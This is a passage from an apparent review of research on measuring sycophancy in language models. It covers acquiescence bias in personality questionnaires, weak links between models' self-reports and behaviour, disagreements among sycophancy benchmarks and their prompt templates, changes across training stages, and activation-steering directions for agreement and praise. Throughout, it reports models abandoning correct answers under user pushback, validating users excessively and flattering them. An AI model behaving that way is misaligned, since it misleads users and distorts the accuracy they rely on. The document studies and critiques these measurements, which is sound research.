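By the formula, bias accounts for (1 + .68)/2, or 84%, of the variation in neuroticism between models and (1 − .82)/2, or 9%, of the variation between people. Across all five traits, the share is 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items, but leaving them out only reduced the correlations to between +.55 and +.74. Trouble with the word "not" does not explain the result either, since dropping the reverse-worded items that contain a negation hardly changed it.

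Bias also explains why questionnaires for models can look reliable. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 tests, including 24 measures of risk-taking, some of which used choices rather than self-descriptions. In choices between lotteries, labeling the risky option A in some problems and B in others serves the same purpose as reverse wording. The more reverse items a test contained, the less its items correlated with one another. Across the 29 tests, the correlation between these two measures was −.95 in models and −.41 in people. On tests with few or no reverse items, the models' alphas ran from .85 to .96. On balanced tests, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −.52. Alpha can be negative because researchers flip the scores of reverse items before adding them up, so a habit of agreeing raises half the scores and lowers the other half.

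Contreras's data contain an independent example. He gave his 25 models a standard Big Five inventory alongside his own questionnaire. The extraversion scale had an alpha of .932 on its forward-worded items but .167 when he included the reverse-worded ones. He then used only the forward-worded items, which raises the alpha but leaves the bias in the score.

Meyer and colleagues doubt that the bias is sycophancy caused by training models to please users, because some models leaned towards agreeing with statements and others towards disagreeing. Training models to make a good impression would not produce the bias either. A model trained this way would agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", and the formula would score this as low neuroticism, not as bias.

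The 81–90% figure concerns differences between models. If similar training had made all 56 models equally agreeable, they would vary little in that trait, and bias would account for most of the remaining variation. However, the estimated trait levels clustered near the midpoint of the scale, which does not suggest a strong shared disposition. A more serious limitation is that 46 of the models were open ones with 70 billion parameters or fewer. The ten proprietary models averaged about half as much bias as the open ones (.23 against .48), though still more than the human average of .09. Among the open models, size made little difference. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models lack stable dispositions or whether tests written for people, with items about enjoying parties, cannot detect them. They also suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items, an easy remedy that nobody has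 yet tested.

### Comparing a model's score with a person's

Even with the bias removed, a 4 from a model would mean the same as a 4 from a person only if the test had measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing in the same way in both populations. A model and a person with the same level of a trait should then give the same answers on average.

The earlier studies that Contreras reviews found several ways in which personality questionnaires fail when given to language models. Florian Dorner and colleagues gave three models a Big Five inventory and found that the models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, by up to 1.5 points on the scale. The answers also lacked the pattern that groups human answers into five traits, and the standard human factor model fitted them very badly even where Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was acceptable.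 In other studies, translating an item changed scores by 5–20%, and models refused standard human scales about 30% of the time. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues found that, as models answered more items in a row, their answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The shift was greater in more capable models.

A claim that a model is more agreeable than 90% of people therefore has no clear meaning. Comparisons between models can also be unreliable, because a test may work differently in a small open model than in a large proprietary one.

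### Where the sycophancy items went

The Big Five inventories have no sycophancy scale. Contreras tried to cover sycophancy in his own questionnaire, where 20 of the 240 agree-or-disagree items were about agreeing with users versus disagreeing honestly. If models' self-descriptions reflected a sycophantic trait, most of these items should load on the same factor.

Nine of the 20 items passed the selection rules, by a count of the published item list, and those nine ended up on four of the five factors.

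| Factor | Items kept | What the items describe |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 3 | Sparing the feelings of users who are attached to their work; agreeing with an opinion it does not share; giving the same feedback whether the user wants praise or criticism |
| Deference | 3 | Evaluating a user's objection before giving way; staying balanced when a user wants reassurance; re-examining the evidence after a challenge |
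| Verbosity | 2 | Softening criticism until the point is lost; playing down disagreement |
| Guardedness | 1 | Caring more about accuracy than about being agreeable |

Deference is the factor closest to sycophancy, but Contreras distinguishes the two. Sycophancy usually means agreeing with what the user believes, whereas Deference also covers keeping to the scope of a request, withholding judgment and treating the user's framing as authoritative. Average scores ran from 1.01 to 1.98 on the five-point scale, so every model rated the description as inaccurate on average. Because the models' scores differ so little, the scale is poorly suited to ranking them.

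The items on the Responsiveness factor are inconsistent in how they score sycophancy. A model raises its score by denying that it spares users' feelings and that it fakes agreement, which are the less sycophantic answers, but also by denying that it gives everyone the same feedback, which is the more sycophantic answer. In all three cases, the model disagrees with the statement.

Contreras worded about half the original items in his questionnaire in reverse, but after selection no scale had items that run in both directions. Disagreement raises the score on all 55 items of Responsiveness and Deference, and agreement raises it on all 45 items of Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity. Meyer and colleagues found that bias produces high alphas under these conditions. A model that scores high on Responsiveness denies both that it treats instructions as a mere starting point and that it follows them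 exactly. The three largest correlations between models' scale scores also have the signs that a general habit of agreeing would produce: Responsiveness correlates −.63 with Boldness and +.43 with Deference, and Deference correlates −.64 with Guardedness.

Contreras acknowledges that a bias toward agreeing may inflate the alphas, though he names only Boldness and Verbosity as scales that lack effective reverse items. A single habit of agreeing would produce one factor, not five, so something else must also distinguish the models' answers. But the absence of a sycophancy factor is weak evidence about sycophancy itself. It shows that models' statements about flattery, criticism and pushback do not vary together, and those statements may not describe how the models behave.

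### From answers to behaviour

Han and colleagues tested 12 trained models on tasks adapted from experimental psychology. In the sycophancy task, a model answers a moral dilemma that has no agreed solution, then sees it again with a user's contrary opinion. Switching to the user's side counts as sycophancy. The researchers looked for links between the models' self-reported traits and their behaviour on this and other tasks. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction known from studies of people, where chance would give 50%. A few of the largest models did better, but the researchers could rule out chance only for Qwen 235B, with 82% of its links in the human direction. Instructing models to play an agreeable character greatly increased their self-reported agreeableness (regression coefficient 3.95) but had no detectable effect on sycophancy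 (0.03, p = .67).

Contreras wrote items about the habits of language models to rule out the possibility that Big Five traits are the wrong ones to ask a model about. The models' self-reports had a mean correlation of only .09 with human ratings, with a confidence interval from −.07 to .18, so even a moderate average relation is unlikely. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as close to average, and people rated it nearly two standard deviations above. The gap also appears without human raters, since self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote.

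For Deference, the correlation with human ratings was −.10, but the ratings had a reliability of only .31, so this correlation is weak evidence by itself. A comparison within the questionnaire is more informative because it doesn't depend on observing behaviour. Besides the 240 statements, Contreras wrote 60 short scenarios in which a model picks the reply it would be most likely to give. Scores from statements and scenarios on the same topics had a mean correlation of −.07, so the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders.

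Another possible explanation, from the dispute over human traits, is that broad traits predict single acts only weakly, even in people. Researchers who correlate agreeableness with one conformity task should therefore not expect a strong correlation. Questions about a specific act predict it better. According to the theory of planned behaviour, what people do depends largely on what they intend to do in that situation, and intentions correlate about .47 with behaviour in human studies. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in four tasks and then gave them those tasks.

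The sycophancy task was again a moral dilemma followed by a contrary opinion. The honesty task measured how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy on factual questions, and how it revised that confidence on review, so it did not test lying. The remaining tasks were a card game that rewards and punishes risk, and a test of stereotyped word associations. Each model went through 54 conditions, which varied the temperature, random seed, system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and questionnaire, which had two contrasting versions. For sycophancy, one version was about judging independently and the other about deferring when uncertain. The researchers calculated correlations across conditions within each model, then averaged them over models.

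When the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. Excluding the word-association task, the average correlation was .40. The best Big Five trait for each task correlated at only .06 or .07, and three of 88 tests of Big Five traits were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance. Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with the same settings, which is closer to how a developer would use such a test. They also checked whether the self-reports and the behaviour each stayed the same in both setups.

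| Task | Self-report with behaviour, same conversation | Self-report with behaviour, separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +.67 | +.53 | +.81 | +.45 |
| Sycophancy | +.47 | −.07 | +.59 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | +.22 | +.12 | +.23 | +.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −.59 | −.66 | +.52 | +.98 |

For sycophancy the link disappeared, with a confidence interval of −.18 to +.02. This was because the models' behaviour changed, while their descriptions of their intentions stayed much the same under both arrangements. In three models, behaviour with the questionnaire present correlated between −.89 and −.96 with behaviour in its absence. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had acted as a mild instruction, so a model that had just rated statements about deferring when uncertain tended to adopt that policy.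 A sycophancy test given straight after questions about sycophancy therefore partly measures the effect of the questions.

Honesty held up much better, though the researchers consider this result provisional because the two versions of its questionnaire were not true opposites, so they could not run one of their checks for response bias. On the association test, models gave more stereotyped answers in the conditions where they said more strongly that they would avoid bias, and giving the questionnaire in a separate conversation did not change this. Across all tasks combined, the link between self-report and behaviour remained clearly positive in separate conversations for only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B.

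The −.07 means that changes in a model's answers about deferring are not matched by changes in its behaviour in another conversation. It is not evidence that models have no sycophantic disposition, because these are correlations within one model, and a constant level of sycophancy would also give a figure near zero. Kocielnik and colleagues add that differences between models in self-report do correspond to differences in behaviour, which could help someone choose among models. Contreras made that comparison with more models and with human raters, and found little evidence of such a link.

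Giving the models 30 personas to play usually made their self-reports more stable between conversations, but it did not restore the link. The correlation for sycophancy rose only to +.09, and the correlation for honesty fell to +.38.

The use of a shared persona may explain why some earlier studies were more favourable. Greg Serapio-García and colleagues reported correlations of about .80 to .90 between the trait scores of the largest trained models and established human benchmarks, and found that personas changed the models' later writing as expected. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that studies using the same persona for answers and writing cannot show which links between the two would remain without that shared context.

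### Scenarios instead of self-descriptions

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, researchers at Google (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used statements from personality questionnaires to test what models recommend to users, instead of asking models to describe themselves. They began with 260 statements from established tests of empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They discarded those with no bearing on advice, such as statements about sweating when anxious, and rewrote each of the remaining 155 as a tendency to recommend something. For example, a statement about trying to see things from the other person's side when upset became a tendency to recommend that users do so. A language model then generated 16 situational judgment tests for each tendency. In each test, a user faces a realistic dilemma with two courses of action, one that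 fits the statement and one that goes against it. The researchers kept only the tests that three people approved, which left 2,262.

The models answer in their own words, and another language model decides which of the two actions each answer recommends. The researchers checked 100 of these decisions by hand, and all were correct. This format avoids much of what distorts questionnaires, because a model cannot favour the high end of a rating scale or the option labelled A. The conversations also resemble what people use these models for. However, the researchers told the models to commit to one action, so the scores do not measure how often a model would normally hedge.

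Each scenario comes from a questionnaire item, so the researchers could compare 25 models' self-reports with their advice on matching content. The advice differed considerably from the self-reports. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) give impulsiveness as an example in a Google Research post with the same title. Models often rate themselves low on impulsiveness, but their advice leans towards it. A model might endorse thinking before acting, then tell a user to seize a time-sensitive opportunity before checking the practical details.

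Even on dilemmas that split human participants about evenly, a model recommended the same action in more than 90% of repeated samples on average. Those samples all used the same wording, so this consistency does not rule out the sensitivity to paraphrase that Tosato and colleagues found. Different models also tended to recommend the same action, with average agreement of at least 83%, which leaves limited room for them to differ in disposition.

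Better instruments can observe a model's behaviour instead of relying on its doubtful self-description, but observing a behaviour is not enough to establish a trait. A model's average score over hundreds of scenarios may combine a general tendency to give impulsive advice with habits specific to travel bookings or quarrels at work. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check whether the models that give impulsive advice about travel also give it about quarrels. Benchmarks that score sycophantic behaviour directly need the same check.

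## Sycophancy as measured by different benchmarks

Sycophancy benchmarks avoid the weaknesses of self-report by recording what a model does when a user is wrong, upset or proud of poor work. They differ widely in which of these situations they test. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours in them along two dimensions. The first is whether the model defers to the user's position, such as a factual claim or a moral opinion, or to the user as a person, by protecting their pride or feelings. The second is whether it does so explicitly, by agreeing or praising, or implicitly, through tone, framing and omission. The table gives the number of papers on each combination; some papers count more than once.

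| | Position: verifiable claims | Position: opinions and values | Person: abilities and character | Person: emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Most of what researchers know about sycophancy concerns models that openly endorse a user's view, usually a mistaken factual claim. Only one paper covers models that lower their standards, without saying so, for a user they take to be less able.

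Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about what it is. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of only .184. The average of all 106 had a reliability of .960, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts for that many raters, but any two experts may still disagree considerably about which behaviours are sycophantic. On average, the researchers rated deference to a user's position about equally sycophantic whether it was explicit (1.13) or implicit (1.20). They rated explicit deference to the person at 1.15 and implicit deference to the person at 0.14, close to neutral.

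### What the tests make a model do

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro keep their answers to mathematical and medical questions when a user objects. The weakest objection was a plain contradiction, and successively stronger versions added a claim of expertise, then a justification, then an invented citation. Objections came either after the model's answer ("in-context") or with the question ("preemptive"). Another language model graded the answers, and any change from right to wrong or from wrong to right counted as sycophancy. By this definition, the models were sycophantic in 58.19% of cases.

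ELEPHANT covers advice, where there is often no correct answer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, borrow the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in company, and define social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much. Their test has four dimensions:

- validation, or telling users that their feelings and perspective are justified
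- indirectness, or hedging where clear guidance would help
- framing, or accepting a doubtful premise without questioning it
- moral sycophancy, or taking the user's side in a conflict whichever side that is

The prompts include 3,027 open requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer in the wrong. GPT-4o decides whether each response shows the behaviour. A model's score on these two sets is its rate minus the rate in human responses to the same prompts, so a score of 0 means it affirms users as often as people do. On the open requests, models validated the user in 72% of responses, while people did so in 22%.

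*Syco-bench* consists of four tests. They measure how far a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument, how much its position shifts towards the user's, how much it favours an idea because it is told the user came up with it, and how readily it plays along with delusional statements.

The three benchmarks have little content in common, so if the same models did badly on all of them, that would be good evidence of a general tendency to please.

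### Whether the scores agree

The best-known comparison suggests that different benchmarks do not rank models' sycophancy in the same order. On SycEval, Gemini was the most sycophantic (62.47%) and ChatGPT the least (56.71%), with Claude in between. On every dimension of ELEPHANT's open requests and its posts about wrongdoing, GPT-4o scored highest of the three developers' models and Gemini lowest. Cheng and colleagues infer that different types of sycophancy are not straightforwardly correlated.

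The reversal is weak evidence for this, because three models ranked at random would come out in exactly the reverse order one time in six. The two teams also tested different versions of Gemini (1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash), and less than six percentage points separated the top and bottom models on SycEval. About three quarters of the changes counted in SycEval were from a wrong answer to a right one, so Gemini may have come first partly because it accepted more corrections.

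*Syco-bench* compares different tests of sycophancy on one set of models. Its results page reports substantial differences between models on each test but describes the relationships between the tests as "generally weak". It suggests that the tests may measure independent aspects of sycophancy, or that some of them may not fit the concept well. Unreliable scores and a small number of models could also produce weak correlations.

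Suppose two of the tests correlate .30. If each has a reliability of .90, correcting for error raises the correlation only to .33, and the tests measure mostly different things. If each has a reliability of .40, the corrected correlation is .75, and the tests may measure nearly the same thing unreliably. Sampling error matters just as much. With 10 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .30 runs from −.41 to .78; with 100 models, it still runs from .11 to .47. An analyst therefore needs the reliabilities and the number of models before deciding whether the tests measure different things.

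Even a true correlation of .30 would be consistent with a weak general tendency. A single factor behind all four tests could account for 30% of the variation in each score, compared with 23% in Hartshorne and May's cheating tests.

ELEPHANT allows a more direct check because it measures the same three dimensions in two settings, the open requests and the posts about wrongdoing. The table shows each dimension's correlation between the two settings, calculated from the published scores of the 11 models, with and without one unusual model.

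| Dimension | All 11 models | Without Gemini | Without Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirectness | .85 | .83 | .86 |
| Framing | .62 | .09 | .63 |
| Validation | −.14 | −.16 | .29 |

Indirectness carries over well from the open requests to the posts about wrongdoing, so a model that hedges when asked how to make friends also hedges when the user has behaved badly. The correlation for framing depends almost entirely on Gemini, which challenged users' premises far more than the other models did. Validation shows no sign of carrying over, largely because Qwen validated users less than any other model on the open requests and more than nearly any other on the posts about wrongdoing. The correlation for validation is −.14, but with so few models the interval runs from −.68 to .50, so a moderate positive relation remains possible.

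The dimensions also correlate differently in the two settings. On the open requests, indirectness and framing correlate .93 with each other and about .1 with validation. On the posts about wrongdoing, indirectness and framing correlate only .35, while validation correlates .70 with indirectness and .84 with framing. Campbell and Fiske expected a real set of traits to show a similar pattern under every method, and these scores don't. Only indirectness carries over from one setting to the other, and it is also the dimension that most resembles a habit of style. A model might hedge in the same way out of caution rather than sycophancy.

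### How the pushback template changes the score

Benchmarks can also disagree because each one measures features of its own prompts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audited SycEval for this problem. In SycEval, Fanous and colleagues had found more sycophancy when the objection came before the model's answer than when it came after (61.75% against 56.52%), and attributed the difference to timing. But at the two weaker strengths, the objections also differed in content, since the early one proposed a particular answer and the late one only told the model that it was wrong.

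Gupta and colleagues therefore added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer. They tested it on three small open models, in five combinations of model and task format. Naming an answer made the models adopt the user's answer more often, by 14.1 to 48.9 percentage points. When early and late objections both named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five combinations, and the models gave way less when the objection came first. The breakdown by strength of objection supports this explanation. For Llama 3.1 8B answering in its own words, naming an answer raised the rate by 49.5 points for the plain contradiction and 47.5 for the claim of expertise, but by only a few points for the stronger objections, which already contained an answer.

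SycEval's objections end with an instruction to give just the correct answer, concisely, which is there only to make grading easier. The audit also tested where this instruction appears. When Gupta and colleagues moved it, word for word, from the objection to the original question, Llama 3.1 8B gave way 5.1 points less often and Qwen3 4B did not change. In a multiple-choice version, after a similar move, Qwen2.5 3B abandoned correct answers 19.0 points more often and Qwen3 4B did so 7.8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. The two instructions were worded slightly differently in that version, but this would not easily explain why the models moved in opposite directions.

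These shifts are about as large as the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models in the original SycEval results, or much larger, so changing the template could reorder the models. The audit covered models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger commercial models that Fanous and colleagues tested may be less sensitive to the template. Chance doesn't explain the shifts, because when Gupta and colleagues reran one combination with fresh random draws, every comparison came out within one point of its first value. A developer who only reran the test would therefore not notice how much the score depends on the template.

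### Users who are right

A test in which the user is always wrong cannot distinguish good judgment from stubbornness. A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score, but it will also ignore a user who spots a real mistake. SycEval's headline rate of 58.19% has the opposite problem because it combines changes to correct answers with changes to incorrect ones. Fanous and colleagues call these progressive and regressive sycophancy, and they account for 43.52 and 14.66 percentage points of the total, respectively. A model that accepted every valid correction and resisted every invalid one would still get a high sycophancy rate if many of its initial answers were wrong.

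Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting the two rates separately, and their results for Qwen2.5 3B show why. When the user objected without naming an answer, the model abandoned 18.5% of its correct answers and corrected 12.1% of its wrong ones. When the user named an answer, those rates rose to 43.5% and 77.8%. The first rate alone would suggest that naming an answer made the model much worse. Both rates together show that the model followed the user more when the user named an answer, whether that answer was right or wrong, and that it followed correct users more often than incorrect ones. This difference need not reflect good judgment, since the model may have been less sure of the answers it got wrong.

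Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures whether a model accepts correct suggestions and resists incorrect ones. The *FIGS* benchmark (2026) adds a check on whether the user gave the model a reason to change its answer. A model that switches from a wrong answer to a right one because the user sounded annoyed has still given in to pressure. *FIGS* also covers a fault that SycEval misses, in which a model keeps its correct answer but praises the user without good reason.

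Cheng and colleagues test sycophancy in moral conflicts by presenting models with both sides. They took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. At most one person in each pair should be told they did nothing wrong, but on average the models told both so in 48% of pairs. This comparison separates sycophancy from unusual moral standards, because even a lenient judge with a consistent view of the quarrel would have to side with one person. It does not detect the opposite fault, since a model that blamed every user would score zero.

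### Sycophancy at successive stages of training

Finished models differ in many ways, such as size, developer and training data, that can affect their scores. Comparing one model at different stages of training removes some of these differences. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then usually fine-tunes it on example instructions paired with good responses, and then trains it to produce the responses that people or other models prefer. If one tendency produces the various sycophancy scores, they should rise and fall together across these stages.

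*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tests three open models at every major stage of training. It uses three tests: SycEval, counting only changes from right to wrong answers; ELEPHANT; and an opinion test by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which a user describes their background and beliefs before asking the model to take a side. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

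| Model and stage | SycEval | Opinion test | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B, base to fine-tuned | −12.5 | +20.4 | +35.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base to fine-tuned | −17.9 | +8.0 | +31.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, base to fine-tuned | −8.1 | +12.7 | +27.0 |
| SmolLM3 3B, fine-tuned to final | −10.8 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B, fine-tuned to final | +7.4 | +13.9 | +2.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, fine-tuned to final | −5.2 | +8.7 | −0.5 |

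From their base versions to their fine-tuned versions, all three models became more likely to echo opinions and protect the user's face, and less likely to abandon correct answers. After fine-tuning, the three scores rose together only in OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues instead conclude from the data that preference training is probably not the main source of sycophancy, because the fine-tuned models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training.

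Scores on the opinion test and ELEPHANT rise together after fine-tuning, but this is limited evidence of a common tendency. Fine-tuning turns a program that continues text into one that converses, which will change almost any measure of conversational manner. The fall in SycEval scores is also ambiguous, since a model may keep more of its answers because it gives less weight to the user's objection or because it has become more confident in those answers.

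Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated these two possibilities in 13 versions of models from five families. On multiple-choice questions, they read off the probability that a model gave to each option. Its lead is the logarithm of the probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user will suggest. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead:

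push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2 in two models. The first began with a lead of 1, so it switches. The second began with a lead of 3, meaning it thought its own answer was about 20 times as likely, so it keeps that answer. The suggestion influenced both equally, but only the first would score as sycophantic on a benchmark that counts changed answers. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty, without a matching gain in accuracy. Part of what looks like resistance to users is therefore just a larger lead, which also makes a model less likely to accept a correction when its answer is wrong.

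With firmness held constant, later training affected two behaviours differently. A suggestion included with the question already influenced every base model. Base models also responded more to a professor's suggestion than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong, and later training hardly changed this order. In ten comparisons between pairs of suggestions, repeated across model families and datasets, the same suggestion had more influence on both the base and final models in 196 of 200 cases. When the user instead replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most base models usually kept their answer. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, at every level of firmness. In the most extreme case, the fine-tuned OLMo 2 adopted a wrong answer that the user proposed in this second turn on all of the items where its original answer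 was firmest.

The two studies disagree about whether fine-tuning makes models more or less likely to abandon correct answers under pushback. Base models did so more often than their fine-tuned descendants in Yang and colleagues' data, but less often in Yao and colleagues' data. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues used SycEval's full range of objections, including arguments and invented citations, and had a language model grade free-form answers, whereas Yao and colleagues used short objections and scored single-letter answers. Some of the gap depends on whether the user proposes a different answer. When the user did so in Yao and colleagues' test, Llama's base model gave up about half its correct answers, much closer to the 59% that Yang and colleagues found. This does not explain why later training appears to help in one study and harm in the other.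 Although giving up a correct answer under pushback is the most thoroughly studied form of sycophancy, whether a stage of training appears to make a model better or worse can still depend on the test used.

### The case for one construct

The best evidence that different forms of sycophancy occur together comes from people's impressions of chatbots. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 participants across three samples each read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot on a list of statements. The final scale keeps eight of the original 30 statements, grouped into three factors. Uncritical Agreement covers supporting the user's viewpoint without disagreeing or questioning assumptions. Obsequiousness covers flattery, eagerness to please and trying to win the user's favor, and Excitement covers enthusiasm for the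 conversation.

The scale does well on the usual statistical tests. Cronbach's alpha was .86 in the sample of 291 people used to establish the scale and .83 in a new sample of 295. Unlike many questionnaires given to language models, it includes reverse-worded statements. The three factors correlated between .27 and .62 in one sample and between .44 and .58 in the other. Three factors fitted the ratings clearly better than one, but Rehani and colleagues estimate that a general factor shared by all eight statements accounts for 70% of the variation in total scores in the first sample and 61% in the second. On these figures, people perceive something like a general sycophancy with three distinguishable parts.

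The parts of the score relate differently to trust. In the first of the two samples, participants trusted a chatbot less if they found it obsequious (a correlation of −.26) and more if they found it excited (.24). The total score also correlated with perceived empathy (.32 and .24 in the two samples), so a developer who minimized the total score might end up with a colder chatbot.

These correlations are between readers' perceptions of conversations, which can be related for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Like the classmates in Campbell and Fiske's example, a reader who finds a chatbot ingratiating may rate it worse on every statement. The study's design also strengthens the correlations. In the two samples that established the scale, the researchers had instructed the chatbot either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. Because one instruction changed both agreement and flattery,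 the two would correlate across conversations even if ordinary models that flatter a lot were no more likely than others to agree uncritically.

Using language models as raters makes this problem worse. Rehani and colleagues had three of them apply the scale to all 838 conversations in the collection. Human readers saw a large difference between the two kinds of chatbot in agreement and obsequiousness (2.17 and 1.85 standard deviations in the first of the two samples) but only a modest one in excitement (0.46). In the language models' ratings, the two kinds differed by at least 3.5 standard deviations on all three. These ratings evidently separated the sycophantic chatbots from the others, but they distinguished the parts of sycophancy much less sharply than people's ratings did, so a researcher who relied on them would find a more unified trait than human readers perceive. Nobody has yet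 reported whether the ordinary, uninstructed models that people rate as most obsequious also abandon correct answers most often.

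## Sycophancy inside the model

Benchmarks compare the outputs of different models. Even if the models that flatter most also abandon correct sums most often, each model could produce the two behaviours by separate processes. Researchers who can run a model themselves can record what it computes while it flatters a user, compare this with what it computes while it abandons a correct sum, and alter the computation behind one behaviour to see whether the other changes too.

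### Finding a direction and testing it

A language model processes text in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, every word or word fragment has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers (3,584 in Gemma 2 9B) that later layers use and add to. Researchers can treat each activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number, then look for the direction in which the points move when the model behaves in a certain way.

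The simplest way to find out is to subtract averages. Researchers collect some replies that show the behaviour and some that don't, record the activation at the same place in each, and calculate

w = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If replies that praise the user average (3, 1) and other replies average (1, 1), the praise direction is the difference, (2, 0). Whatever is equally common in both groups, such as the topic, cancels out. Any other difference between the groups stays in the direction, even if it has nothing to do with praise.

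To compare two directions, researchers calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If the direction for accepting false claims were (0, 3), its cosine with the praise direction would be 0, and if it were (2, 2), the cosine would be .71. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. With 3,584 dimensions, their cosine is typically within about .02 of zero. A large cosine therefore needs an explanation, which might be a common cause or only a similar writing style in the two sets of examples.

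A cosine describes geometry and can't show that the model uses a direction. To test that, researchers add the direction to the activation h while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αw

The number α sets how strongly the direction is added, and a negative α subtracts it. If adding the praise direction makes the model praise people more, the direction affects praise. If the model also accepts more false claims, the two behaviours probably depend on something in common. Researchers can also remove a direction from the activations and check whether the behaviour persists.

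### False agreement, correct agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025; since revised) applied these methods to false agreement, correct agreement and praise. In its examples, a user states a belief, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and asks what the model thinks. False agreement is repeating the user's wrong answer, and correct agreement is repeating a right one. Praise is an exaggerated compliment to the user, whichever answer the model gives. The researchers used nine sets of sums and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user gave no opinion. They introduced the user as a professor of mathematics, so that calling the user brilliant for a simple subtraction would clearly be excessive.

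In Qwen3 30B, the directions for false and correct agreement had a cosine similarity of about .99 in the early layers. The similarity began to fall around layer 10, reached about .07 by layer 25, and partly recovered from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below .2 at every layer. Four other models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

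Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three models along each direction, one layer at a time. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points. The last column shows the share of layers where the target behaviour changed by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as any other behaviour.

| Model | Direction | Change in target behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour | Selective layers |
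|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | False agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| Qwen3 30B | Correct agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | False agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| Qwen3 4B | Correct agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | False agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
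| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

The results for praise are good evidence that flattery and agreement can change separately, although in Llama the praise direction also noticeably changed agreement. The researchers measured praise by having the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective, so the figures don't measure how often the model would produce a compliment unprompted.

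The results for the two kinds of agreement are harder to interpret. Because of the filter on questions, the unsteered models already agreed with all the correct claims and almost none of the false ones. Adding a direction that made a model agree more in general could therefore raise only false agreement, and subtracting it could lower only correct agreement. The main steering test added the false-agreement direction and subtracted the correct-agreement one, so the effects would have looked selective even if both directions captured the same general tendency to agree.

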